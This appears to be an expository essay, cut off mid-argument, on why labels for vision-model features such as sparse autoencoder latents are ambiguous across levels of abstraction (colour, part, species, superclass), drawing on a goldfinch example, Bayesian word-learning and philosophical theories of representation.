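# Colour, part, species or superclass: the ambiguity of image features across levels of abstraction

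## What a patch of yellow on a goldfinch can stand for

Vision models are neural networks that take an image and return something about it, such as a class name or a caption. To do this, they compute many thousands of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. They call one such number a *feature*. To interpret a feature, they usually collect its *top-activating images*, the images on which it takes its highest values, and describe what those images have in common.

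The images that most strongly activate a feature often have several things in common. Suppose they are all photographs of male American goldfinches in summer, bright yellow birds with black wings, and the high values in each photograph fall on the bird's breast. The feature could be detecting yellow, a breast, a goldfinch or a bird, since every photograph fits all four descriptions. Each description is a *reading* of the feature, a candidate answer to what it represents. Readings differ in *level* when one is more general than another, as "bird" is more general than "goldfinch". Someone who labels the feature "yellow" will expect it to activate on a lemon, while someone who labels it "goldfinch" will expect it not to.

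Published lists of concepts show the same mixture. CLIP is a widely used model trained on pairs of images and captions, and *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) lists the top concepts behind its predictions for the class American Goldfinch. They include "a yellow throat and breast", "a small, sparrow-like bird" and, less expectedly, "chili peppers". The first ties a colour to parts of the body, the second describes a kind of bird, and the third shares little with a goldfinch except perhaps its colour.

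### Patches and their vectors

Many current vision models are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that the transformer, an architecture already standard for text, can classify images very well from a plain sequence of image patches if it is first trained on a large amount of data. A *patch* is a small square of the image. In a common configuration, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 by 16, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) contrasts this with a sequence of single pixels, which would have 50,176 elements. Because a transformer compares every element of its input with every other, using patches reduces the number of comparisons from about 2.5 billion to about 38,000.

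The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the steps that follow. The model lists a patch's colour values (768 numbers for a 16-by-16 patch with three colour channels) and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get the patch's vector. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position, so that it can distinguish identical squares of yellow in different corners. The model also puts an extra vector, the class token, in the sequence and later predicts the label from it. In the transformer layers, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from all of them. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes the same design in DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions.

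Every layer has one vector per patch, and researchers still call that vector "the patch" at the final layer, even though by then it also carries information from elsewhere in the image.

Models divide images into different grids. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) takes its vectors from Gemma-4, a model that handles images and text, at 280 positions. These form 14 rows of 20 on a canvas of 960 by 672 pixels, so each position covers a 48-by-48-pixel square. On the more common grid of 196 patches, a goldfinch that fills a quarter of the frame covers about 49 patches, and its breast covers perhaps ten. A patch in the middle of the breast contains only yellow pixels and a little feather texture.

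### Neurons, directions and latents

The simplest feature is a neuron, which here means one of the numbers in the patch vector $x$. A more general feature is a direction, which is a fixed list of weights $d$, one for each number in $x$. Its value on a patch is the weighted sum $d \cdot x$. A neuron is the direction that gives weight 1 to one number and 0 to the rest.

Many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) names superposition as one potential cause, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The paper's experiments use a small language model, but their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, has since become common in work on vision.

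A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rebuilds a model's vectors from a small number of parts. It has a dictionary of several thousand vectors, each as long as a patch vector. For a given patch, the SAE's encoder computes one number for every dictionary entry, and most of these numbers are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry by its number and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together until the sum comes close to the original vector with only a few entries active. In symbols,

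$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of that entry on the patch. Each entry is a *latent*, and its activation is a feature like any other: one number per patch.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train their SAEs by minimising

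$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active, at the price of a poorer reconstruction. Their dictionary for a CLIP model has 24,576 entries, 32 times the length of the patch vector. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use 8,192 entries for vectors of 512 numbers, and on average twelve latents are active on a patch.

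Twelve latents represent the 512 numbers for a patch on the goldfinch's breast. One of them might respond to yellow wherever it occurs and another to small birds, or a single latent might respond only to yellow-breasted birds. Stevens and colleagues' loss contains no term for colours, parts or species, or for how general a latent should be. It is low for any set of latents that reconstructs the vectors accurately with little activation. A general latent can even stay inactive on inputs that a more specific latent already covers, a failure researchers call absorption.

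A latent's depth in the network is a rough guide to what it represents. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports on SAEs for six of the 24 layers of a large CLIP model. Latents from early layers captured colours and simple textures, those from middle layers captured objects, and those from late layers captured whole scenes. This suggests that "yellow" is a more likely meaning for an early latent than for a late one. But the pattern is a tendency across thousands of latents, so it doesn't settle what any particular latent means.

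The vocabulary in this literature is loose. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses "SAE features", "concepts", "neurons" and "codes" interchangeably.

### How a feature gets its label

A feature has one value per patch, but ranking images requires one value per image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* uses the highest patch value, so an image with a single yellow patch in a corner can score the same as one filled by a yellow bird. The top-ranked images become the evidence for the label, usually together with a heat map that overlays each patch's value on the picture. The heat map is good for ruling out the background. High values on the bird and low values on the thistle it sits on, for example, rule out "thistle" as the label. The heat map is much less useful for deciding whether the goldfinch feature stands for yellow, the breast, the goldfinch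 or birds in general, because all of these occupy the same patches.

A person or a model then has to label the feature. In one of their studies, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed crowd workers the five top-activating images of a latent, with the active regions marked, and asked for a label of one or two words. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) has an explicit rule for labelling by hand, which is to write the most specific short description that applies to all of the top 20 images for a concept. It also gives the 20 images to the multimodal model GPT-4o, with "Red cars" as an example of a good answer. The rule sets the level of abstraction by convention. Twenty photographs of male goldfinches would yield "male American goldfinches", even if the feature responded nearly as strongly to a canary in the 21st image.

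Automatic labelling has the same difficulty. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) studied how multimodal language models label features from sets of images. They warn that images with high activations share co-varying attributes, which are properties that occur together, as yellow and breast do in a set of goldfinch photographs. The images with the strongest responses can also be atypical. In their pathology data, a feature for pale tissue staining may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue.

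Another method takes less work and uses no images. It compares a latent's dictionary vector with the vectors that CLIP's text encoder computes for a long list of words, and picks the closest word. The level of the name therefore depends partly on which words are in the list. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes two latents for visibly different sorts of bridge that both received the name "bridges". Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list gave the unchanged latents those names instead.

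Annotators differ in how specific they like a label to be. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) notes that an annotator may call an armchair "furniture", "chair" or "armchair", and that the choice is in principle arbitrary. In practice it is fairly regular. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues proposed in 1976 that every hierarchy of categories has a preferred middle level, the basic level, and the image descriptions in the 2024 paper cluster in the middle of the hierarchy in every language it covers. *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* (2020) adds that the basic level shifts with expertise. A birdwatcher may well write "goldfinch" where most people write "bird", and the difference would reflect the birdwatcher's expertise rather than the feature.

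### Readings that do not form one ladder

When people describe pictures, they mix levels of abstraction. In *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts* (2024), nine participants wrote down what they saw in sets of images. For one set, they wrote "banana" 13 times, "yellow" 8 times and "fruit" twice, naming a kind, a colour and a superclass.

The goldfinch feature could stand for "yellow", "breast", "goldfinch", "bird" or a combination such as "yellow bird". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) uses bird attributes such as has_breast_color::yellow, which combines a colour and a part in one label and is separate from the labels for yellow wings, throats and bellies. Stevens and colleagues selected the wing of a blue jay, looked at other images that activated the same latent, and named the latent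 "blue feathers". Other possible readings were "blue", "wing" and "blue jay".

The labels "yellow", "breast", "goldfinch" and "bird" run roughly from what a patch shows directly to what takes more knowledge to recognise, but this is not an order of generality. One label is more general than another if its *extension*, the set of inputs to which it truly applies, contains everything in the other's extension and more. "Bird" is therefore more general than "goldfinch", but "yellow" is neither more nor less general than "bird", because each applies to some things the other does not. The labels are related in several different ways, and these relations support different conclusions.

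The American goldfinch is a finch, finches are passerines, passerines are birds and birds are animals, so "bird" is one of several superclasses of "goldfinch". A feature that represents "bird" should respond to gulls, owls and penguins as well as goldfinches, while one that represents "goldfinch" should respond to goldfinches but not to the other birds.

**Part to whole.** A breast is part of a bird rather than a kind of bird, so what holds of birds in general (that they lay eggs, say) does not hold of breasts. In image data, though, this relation can look just like the previous one. A photograph of a goldfinch is a photograph of a bird, and so, nearly always, is a photograph of a bird's breast, so counting images cannot distinguish the two relations. Wittenmayer and colleagues link latents as *parent* and *child* when the parent is active on nearly every patch where the child is, and they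 deliberately let these links cover both relations. In their instructions for an automatic judge, "Golden Retriever" and "Tail" are both children of "Dog". This is reasonable for grouping related concepts, but it leaves open whether a latent linked to "bird" represents a kind of bird or a part of one. *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* distinguishes the two, using *specificity* for the series pug, dog, animal and *granularity* for seeing a forest as leaves, branches or trees.

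Yellow is a property that goldfinches share with lemons and taxis, so "yellow" does not imply "goldfinch" or even "bird". "Goldfinch" does not imply "yellow" either, because the male turns olive in winter and the female is a dull yellow-brown that brightens only slightly in summer. Since neither implies the other, they can't be ranked by level of abstraction. "Yellow bird" implies both "yellow" and "bird", so it sits below each of them in a separate hierarchy. A researcher who wants a broader label than "yellow bird" has to decide whether to drop the colour or the category.

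Colours also have levels of abstraction. Canary yellow is a shade of yellow, and yellow is a warm colour. A shade is related to its colour as a kind is to its superclass, since everything canary yellow is yellow. The practical risk of confusing the two is therefore modest. For example, a feature labelled "yellow" may respond only to saturated yellows and miss straw or cream.

All of these relations can appear in the description of one object. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a flowering plant whose species belongs to a family, which in turn belongs to the plants. The plant has flowers, the flowers have petals, and the petals are yellow. A structure like this can hold every reading at once because, unlike a bare label such as "yellow" or "bird", it records which relation each link expresses.

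### Three problems that look similar

A feature is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. No natural phrase covers everything that activates this neuron, whereas several phrases each cover everything that activates the goldfinch feature. The two cases are easy to confuse. A detector that responds only to yellow will activate on goldfinches, lemons and taxis, and someone who considers only kinds of object will see three unrelated things and call it polysemantic. Adding "yellow" to the candidate labels resolves the mistake. Cat faces and car fronts might also have something in common, such as two round shapes on a symmetrical front. This is speculation, but a list of object names cannot rule it out.

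Vagueness concerns where a single label stops applying. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) collected many human judgements on whether a given label fits a given image. Of the 2,781 images for the label "bird", 1,305 came out as a clear yes, 43 as a clear no and 1,433 as ambiguous. Participants in a data challenge had picked these images as likely to fool a classifier, so the share of ambiguous cases would be far lower in an ordinary collection. When people disagree over whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird, they disagree about the boundary of one label. The ambiguity of the goldfinch feature would remain even if every label had a perfectly sharp boundary. The two problems do get mixed up in data from human raters. Parrish and colleagues note that some raters might label a bird by its genus and others by its species, which is a difference of level.

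Some labels are simply wrong. In Wittenmayer and colleagues' dictionary, a latent for baked potatoes was first named "Inspiron", a line of laptops, because its vector encodes only what distinguishes baked potatoes from potatoes in general, and on its own that vector lay closest to an irrelevant word. A case from Stevens and colleagues is more instructive, because the wrong label looked right at first. They had found a CLIP latent that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a latent that also responded to the Brazilian pictures. However, its top-activating images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were of lamps, and the researchers concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. "Brazil" was false of most of what activated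 that latent, whereas "yellow", "breast", "goldfinch" and "bird" are all true of every top-activating image for the goldfinch feature, so rechecking those images will not expose a mistake.

### A probing set of 1,000 images

A *probing set* is a collection of images on which researchers test a feature, including images that may well not activate it. The invented set used here contains 1,000 images, of which 200 show a bird. The breast is visible in 150 of the 200. Of these 150 images, 40 show yellow birds, all with yellow on the breast, and 10 of the 40 birds are goldfinches, all males in summer plumage. The set contains no other goldfinches. Another 60 images show yellow things that are not birds, such as lemons and taxis, and nothing else in the set is yellow. "Breast" means the breast of a bird throughout.

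| Images | Number | yellow | breast | goldfinch | bird | yellow bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinches | 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other yellow birds | 30 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Birds of other colours, breast visible | 110 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Birds of other colours, breast hidden | 50 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Yellow things that are not birds | 60 | yes | no | no | no | no |
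| Everything else | 740 | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Extension of the reading** | **1,000** | **100** | **150** | **10** | **200** | **40** |

The narrowest of the five readings covers 10 images and the broadest covers 200, but all five include the 10 goldfinches. If those 10 are the top-activating images, they are equally consistent with a feature that responds to nothing else in the set and one that responds to 190 more images.

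The counts show how the readings are related. "Yellow" and "bird" both apply to 40 images, while "yellow" also applies to 60 images without birds and "bird" to 160 images of birds that are not yellow. "Breast" applies to 150 of the 200 bird images and to no others, which is the same pattern a kind of bird would produce.

Some of the inclusions in the table hold only because of which images were collected. Every goldfinch in these 1,000 images is yellow, so "goldfinch" implies "yellow bird", but one photograph of a goldfinch in its drab winter plumage would break the implication. "Yellow breast" has no column in the table, but it applies to the same 40 images as "yellow bird", so counting images from this set cannot distinguish a feature for one from a feature for the other. That would require an image of a bird with a yellow back and a white breast, which the set does not contain.

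## Why examples alone leave the level open

The ten goldfinches in the probing set fit all five readings in the table, and a short argument suggests that no collection of top-activating images would do better:

1. Researchers infer a feature's label from a finite set of images that activate it.
2. The images in any such set share several properties. Some are nested, as "goldfinch" is within "bird", and some cross, as "yellow" and "bird" do.
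3. Nothing in the set favours one shared property over another.
4. So the set does not fix the label.

More goldfinch photographs don't help, because they fit every description that the first three did. A canary among the top images would help a little by ruling out "goldfinch", but it would leave "yellow", "breast", "bird" and "yellow bird". Research on how people learn words gives a good reason to reject one step in this argument, the claim that nothing in the set favours one property over another.

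### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine published the original version of this problem in 1960. He imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "gavagai?". The speaker says yes to a second rabbit and no to an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, explains that these answers don't settle the translation. Another linguist could translate the word as "undetached rabbit part" and get the same answers every time, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an ear attached to it. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) quotes Quine's summary: "Point to a rabbit and you have pointed to a stage of a rabbit".

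Quine held that the only facts about meaning are facts about how speakers respond in observable circumstances. Both translations fit all of those facts, so he concluded that neither is uniquely correct.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who try to work out what a machine designates to Quine's linguist. A researcher shows the model an image and records the feature's response, much as the linguist points and records a yes or a no. Telling "breast" from "bird" resembles telling "rabbit part" from "rabbit", since most photographs of a bird show its breast. In the probing set, only the 50 photographs of birds with hidden breasts can help show which of the two the feature responds to.

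Most of the goldfinch readings are easier to separate than Quine's translations, though. His rival translations apply in exactly the same situations, so no amount of pointing can distinguish them, whereas testing the feature on an image of a lemon separates "yellow" from "bird". Unlike the linguist, a researcher can also measure the strength of a response instead of getting only a yes or a no, inspect the model's weights, and edit the image or the feature to observe the effect. The ambiguity of the goldfinch feature is therefore mostly due to a lack of evidence, and further tests can reduce it.

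### The size principle

If the images are a random sample, they can favour one property over others that also fit. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep". The word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" now seems much more likely, because if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four were Dalmatians.

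They tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 22 students saw one or three photographs labelled with an invented word, then chose what else the word applied to from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 96% of the items from the same narrow category (other Dalmatians), 76% of those that matched only at the middle level (other dogs) and 9% of those that matched only at the broadest level (other animals). After three examples from the narrow category, these figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. The two extra Dalmatians fit every meaning that the first had left open, yet people largely stopped applying the word to other dogs. Preschool children did much the same in a simplified version, choosing 94% of the narrow matches and 5% of the middle ones.

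Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with Bayesian inference. They assume that the examples are independent random draws from the word's true extension. If a candidate meaning $h$ covers $\text{size}(h)$ things, the probability of drawing any particular one of them is $1/\text{size}(h)$. For a set $X$ of $n$ examples that all fit $h$, the probability is therefore

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n ,$$

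and it is zero if any example does not fit. They call this the *size principle*. Smaller extensions make the same examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the prior probability of the meaning, and rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives the probability of each meaning after the examples.

The same calculation works for the readings of the goldfinch feature. Suppose a researcher draws images at random from those that activate it and gets only goldfinches. With equal priors for the five readings, the results are:

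| Reading | Images it covers | Probability after one goldfinch | Probability after three goldfinches | Odds for "goldfinch" against it after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goldfinch | 10 | 68% | 98.3% | |
| yellow bird | 40 | 17% | 1.5% | 64 to 1 |
| yellow | 100 | 7% | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |
| breast | 150 | 5% | 0.03% | 3,375 to 1 |
| bird | 200 | 3% | 0.01% | 8,000 to 1 |

The 64, for instance, is $(40/10)^3$. These figures apply when the same photograph can be drawn more than once. If the three photographs must be different, the odds against "yellow bird" rise to about 82 to 1.

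The calculation depends on the list of candidates. "Yellow breast" covers the same 40 images as "yellow bird", so the size principle cannot distinguish them. The reading "one of these three photographs" covers only three images and would beat "goldfinch" by about 37 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum make the general point that if every possible set of things had the same prior probability, the best hypothesis would always be exactly the set of examples. "Goldfinch" comes out ahead only because the labeller has already excluded such arbitrary groupings.

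### Top-activating images are not a random sample

A more serious problem is that top-activating images come from one end of a ranking. Suppose the probing set has 40 yellow birds, 10 of them goldfinches, and a feature responds to all 40, with a value of 10 on the goldfinches, whose yellow is especially saturated, and 6 on the others. Its top ten images will all be goldfinches. Someone who applied the size principle to them would wrongly favour "goldfinch" over "yellow bird" by $4^{10}$ to 1, or more than a million to one.

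How strongly top-ranked goldfinches support the label "goldfinch" depends on how often a yellow-bird feature would also rank the goldfinches first. If half of all yellow-bird features did, finding goldfinches at the top would favour "goldfinch" over "yellow bird" by only 2 to 1. Looking at ten images instead of three would not change those odds, because either kind of feature, if it ranked the goldfinches first, would also have goldfinches in the other seven images.

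People seem to take account of how examples were chosen when they generalise from them. Xu and Tenenbaum describe another study in which an experimenter either labelled three similar objects herself or labelled one and asked the child to find two more, with a sticker as the reward for getting both right. The children who chose picked similar objects to be safe, so both groups saw essentially the same examples. But the children who chose then applied the word more broadly than those the experimenter taught, and adults showed the same difference. This is reasonable, because the choosers did not know the word's meaning and so could not have been sampling from its extension. Ranking images by activation differs in that it does depend on the feature, but the top-ranked images are no more a random sample than the children's choices were.

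One remedy is to show the labeller weaker responses too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies features of a language model, uses up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. For the yellow-bird feature, the top quartile would contain the ten goldfinches, and the other three would contain the 30 other yellow birds. The labeller would see 15 birds that are not goldfinches, so it could reject "goldfinch". However, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the lowest and highest activations of a vision neuron tend to get different categories of explanation, so a single label may not suit the whole range.

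Published complaints about feature labels are mostly that they are too broad, although taking the top images too literally should make them too narrow. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes excessive breadth as a general tendency of automatic explanations for language models. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature's existing label was about web development instructions, but texts written to match that label did not activate the feature at all, because it responded to code in the programming language Dart. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found the label "belt" on a feature for the expression "under someone's belt". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a feature labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres" that was consistently most activated by the word "lively". These papers chose examples to illustrate what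 their own methods improve, so the examples are weak evidence of how common each kind of error is. They do suggest that labellers often fail to draw the narrow conclusion that the size principle supports.

### Near misses

Top-activating images don't show where a feature stops responding. Some of that information comes from a *near miss*, an image that closely resembles the top-activating images but leaves the feature inactive or nearly so. In Xu and Tenenbaum's framework, any hypothesis that covers a negative example has zero probability. If the goldfinch feature stays inactive on a lemon, we can rule out "yellow". If it stays inactive on a red cardinal with its breast in view, we can rule out "breast" and "bird". A canary is more useful because it is yellow, has a breast and is a bird. If the feature stays inactive on a single canary, we can rule out every reading in the table except "goldfinch".

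Randomly chosen negatives are much less useful. For a feature that responds only to goldfinches, 990 of the 1,000 images are inactive. Of these, 740 show neither a bird nor anything yellow and rule out nothing, while only 30 show other yellow birds. A researcher who looked at 50 random inactive images would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no other yellow bird, which would leave "yellow bird" as a possible explanation. This is a reason to look for hard negatives deliberately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests its explanations by supplementing 50 random inactive examples with up to 50 on which a similar feature is active.

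Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, collect near misses for vision models automatically. For each top-activating image, they find the most similar image, by CLIP's image vectors, on which the feature's value is below its average over the probing set. They then give a multimodal model a grid of nine top-activating images and a grid of nine near misses, and ask what is present in the first and absent from the second. For 200 features with three proposed labels each, this produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model was given only the top-activating images. The labels also tracked the features' activations better for all but one of the labelling models tested.

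They also use near misses to choose between labels that already exist. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be the CLIP vector of a top-activating image and $\phi(x^-)$ the vector of its near miss, both scaled to length 1. The method computes

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\, \phi(x^-),$$

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of one vector with the other and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, this removes everything in the first vector that points in the direction of the second. The method combines the results over all the pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector matches best.

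Nearly all of one latent's top-activating images showed a spider on a web, and methods that used only those images labelled the latent "spider" or "garden spider". The near misses showed spiders and insects without webs, and the new method chose "spider web". The fifth-ranked image, a web with no spider on it, supports that choice. But subtraction can remove too much. The near misses for an elephant latent were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared with elephants removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it chose "African elephant".

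The goldfinch feature could easily run into a similar problem. If it represents "yellow bird", all yellow birds activate it, and the most similar image that doesn't will probably show a small brown bird such as a sparrow. The goldfinches differ from the sparrow in being yellow, so the comparison suggests the label "yellow" and leaves out "bird". Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this risk with the example of a neuron for a cat in a carton, which would be labelled "carton" if all its near misses showed cats. A lemon image that failed to activate the goldfinch feature would show that the bird matters too, but a search for the images most similar to a goldfinch is unlikely to return a lemon. Near misses therefore need to differ from the top images in more than one way, and choosing them well requires some idea of the competing interpretations.

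### Why people write "bird"

Human labellers also tend to prefer basic-level names, such as "bird". Lake, in *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*, calls the more specific levels *subordinate* and the more general ones *superordinate*, so "goldfinch" is subordinate and "animal" is superordinate. Rosch and colleagues found that adults almost always use the basic-level name when they name objects spontaneously.

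When Xu and Tenenbaum built this preference into their model by multiplying the prior probability of the basic-level meanings by ten, the correlation between the model and their adult participants' choices rose from 0.89 to 0.99. In the goldfinch example, the same multiplication raises the probability of "bird" after one goldfinch from 3% to 26%, but after three goldfinches it is still only about 0.1%. A few more images would therefore overcome a prior belief in favour of "bird". But the preference is also a habit of speech, so a labeller may notice that every bird in the top images is a goldfinch and still type "bird", because that is what most people call a goldfinch.

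Many labellers won't notice that all ten birds are goldfinches. Someone who can't tell a goldfinch from a canary just sees ten small yellow birds. Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2014), in *The role of color in expert object recognition*, explain that overall shape is enough to recognise something as a bird, but finches, sparrows and warblers have similar shapes, so colour may matter more in telling them apart. In their first experiment, people with no experience of birdwatching checked names such as "robin" and "cardinal" against pictures, and were right 92% of the time when the birds had their natural colours and 86% when the pictures were grey. Experienced birdwatchers use more specific names, but according to earlier work that Hagen and colleagues cite, they are also more likely to mention colour as a cue, so even an expert might label the feature "yellow".

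Real annotations show how much descriptions of one feature can vary. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, wanted to know which neurons of an image classifier respond to the object itself and which respond to things that accompany it, such as the fingers near a plaster. For each neuron they studied, they took the images that the model assigned to a particular class and showed five crowd workers the five that activated the neuron most. The workers also saw heat maps, the name and definition of the class, and versions of the images altered to increase the neuron's activation. They had to decide whether the neuron focused on the main object, on separate objects or on the background, and give a reason.

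The house finch is a small brown bird, and the male has a red head and breast. All five workers answered "main object" for Salient ImageNet's *feature 1667*, one of the neurons tested on this class, but between them their reasons described a colour, several parts, a species and its superclass. One wrote that the focus was on the body of the bird, another on the head and neck, which were bright red compared with the rest of the body, and a third on the bird. The other two mentioned the object's body parts and the house finch's head. Workers gave a similar mixture of feathers, tail and bird for *feature 736*, a neuron tested on peacocks.

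The workers were explaining a choice rather than writing labels, so some of this variety may reflect how much detail each of them bothered to give. Even so, they often used the basic level. Salient ImageNet has similar comments for a second house-finch neuron and for a third, *feature 660*. Of the 15 comments on the three neurons, eight call the animal a bird and three call it a house finch, although every worker had been told the species. "Body of the bird" appears among the comments on all three neurons, so that label would not distinguish them. The workers also could not check how general each neuron was, because they saw only images that the model had classified as house finches. Without images of a cardinal or a tomato, they could not tell whether feature 1667 responds to other red birds, or to red things in general.

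## What would make one reading correct

Suppose a researcher tests the goldfinch feature on all 1,000 images in the probing set and finds that it activates on 45: the 40 yellow birds and five close-up photographs of lemons. People could still disagree about the label. One person might say the feature represents "yellow bird" and makes five mistakes. Another might say it represents "yellow bird or close-up lemon" and makes none. They expect the same response to every image and disagree only about whether the response to a lemon is an error. Testing more images wouldn't settle this, because the second person could add any new exception to the label in the same way.

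Philosophers call what a state represents its *content*. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, why does the state represent dogs rather than dogs or badly lit horses? The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because it always seems possible to turn an error into a correct response by adding its cause to the content with an "or". Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the same problem arises for trained models, because an activation correlates with many things.

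### What the frog's eye detects

The standard test case is a frog. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, placed frogs in front of an aluminium hemisphere, moved objects around its inner surface with magnets, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. One of the four main groups of fibres they found, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects that move into view, but not to changes in the room lighting or to long straight edges. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not at all when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it.

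Lettvin and colleagues named each group after the quality that excited its fibres most, much as researchers now label features by the images that activate them most. They were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". The frog's behaviour doesn't settle which name is correct. A frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one, and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

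The visual state that makes a frog snap could represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct reading is still in dispute. "Small, dark, moving thing" describes an appearance, as "yellow" does, and "fly" names a kind of animal, as "goldfinch" does. "Food" instead describes what the object is good for. We can't give a network's feature that kind of reading until we consider what the network was trained to do.

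### Theories based on causes

In Fred Dretske's 1981 account, a state carries the information that something is the case if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is the case is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell, which indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it. If squirrels started ringing doorbells, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

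In a pond where every small, dark, moving thing is a fly and every fly is food, the frog's state carries the information that something small, dark and moving is present, that it is a fly, and that it is food. The goldfinch feature carries the information that an image shows something yellow, because all 45 images that activate it do, but not that an image shows a bird, because only 40 of them (89%) do. If the feature had responded only to the ten goldfinches, it would have carried the information in all five readings.

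Information can therefore rule out some readings, but often leaves several. It also leaves no room for error. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* raises the problem of how a state could misrepresent something whose presence it guarantees. Dretske answered that content is fixed during a learning period, so later responses to other things can be errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends. He added that a fox shown to the learner just before the end would also have triggered the "dog" state, so the learner might just as well have learned "dog or fox".

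The first of these objections is weaker for a neural network, since its weights usually stop changing at a known step. The second still applies. A close-up of a lemon shown at the last step of training would have activated the goldfinch feature, so we can't tell from the end of training whether the network had learned "yellow bird" or "yellow bird or close-up of a lemon".

In Fodor's own theory, a state's content is the cause on which its other causes depend, a relation he called *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes trigger the "dog" state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes didn't. Similarly, if lemons activate the goldfinch feature only because they look like yellow birds, its content is "yellow bird" and its activation by lemons is an error.

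This reasoning supports reading the frog's state as "small, dark, moving thing". Flies trigger the state only because they look like that. If all flies turned white, they would no longer trigger it, but other small, dark, moving things still would.

By similar reasoning, the theory implies that a visual state triggered by a dog does not represent the dog. The dog triggers the state only through patterns of light on the retina. If only one pattern can trigger it, the state represents that pattern. If many patterns can, none of them is the cause on which all the others depend, so the state has no content. An image likewise affects a vision model's features only through pixel values, so the theory may imply that a "bird" feature represents a pattern of pixels or nothing.

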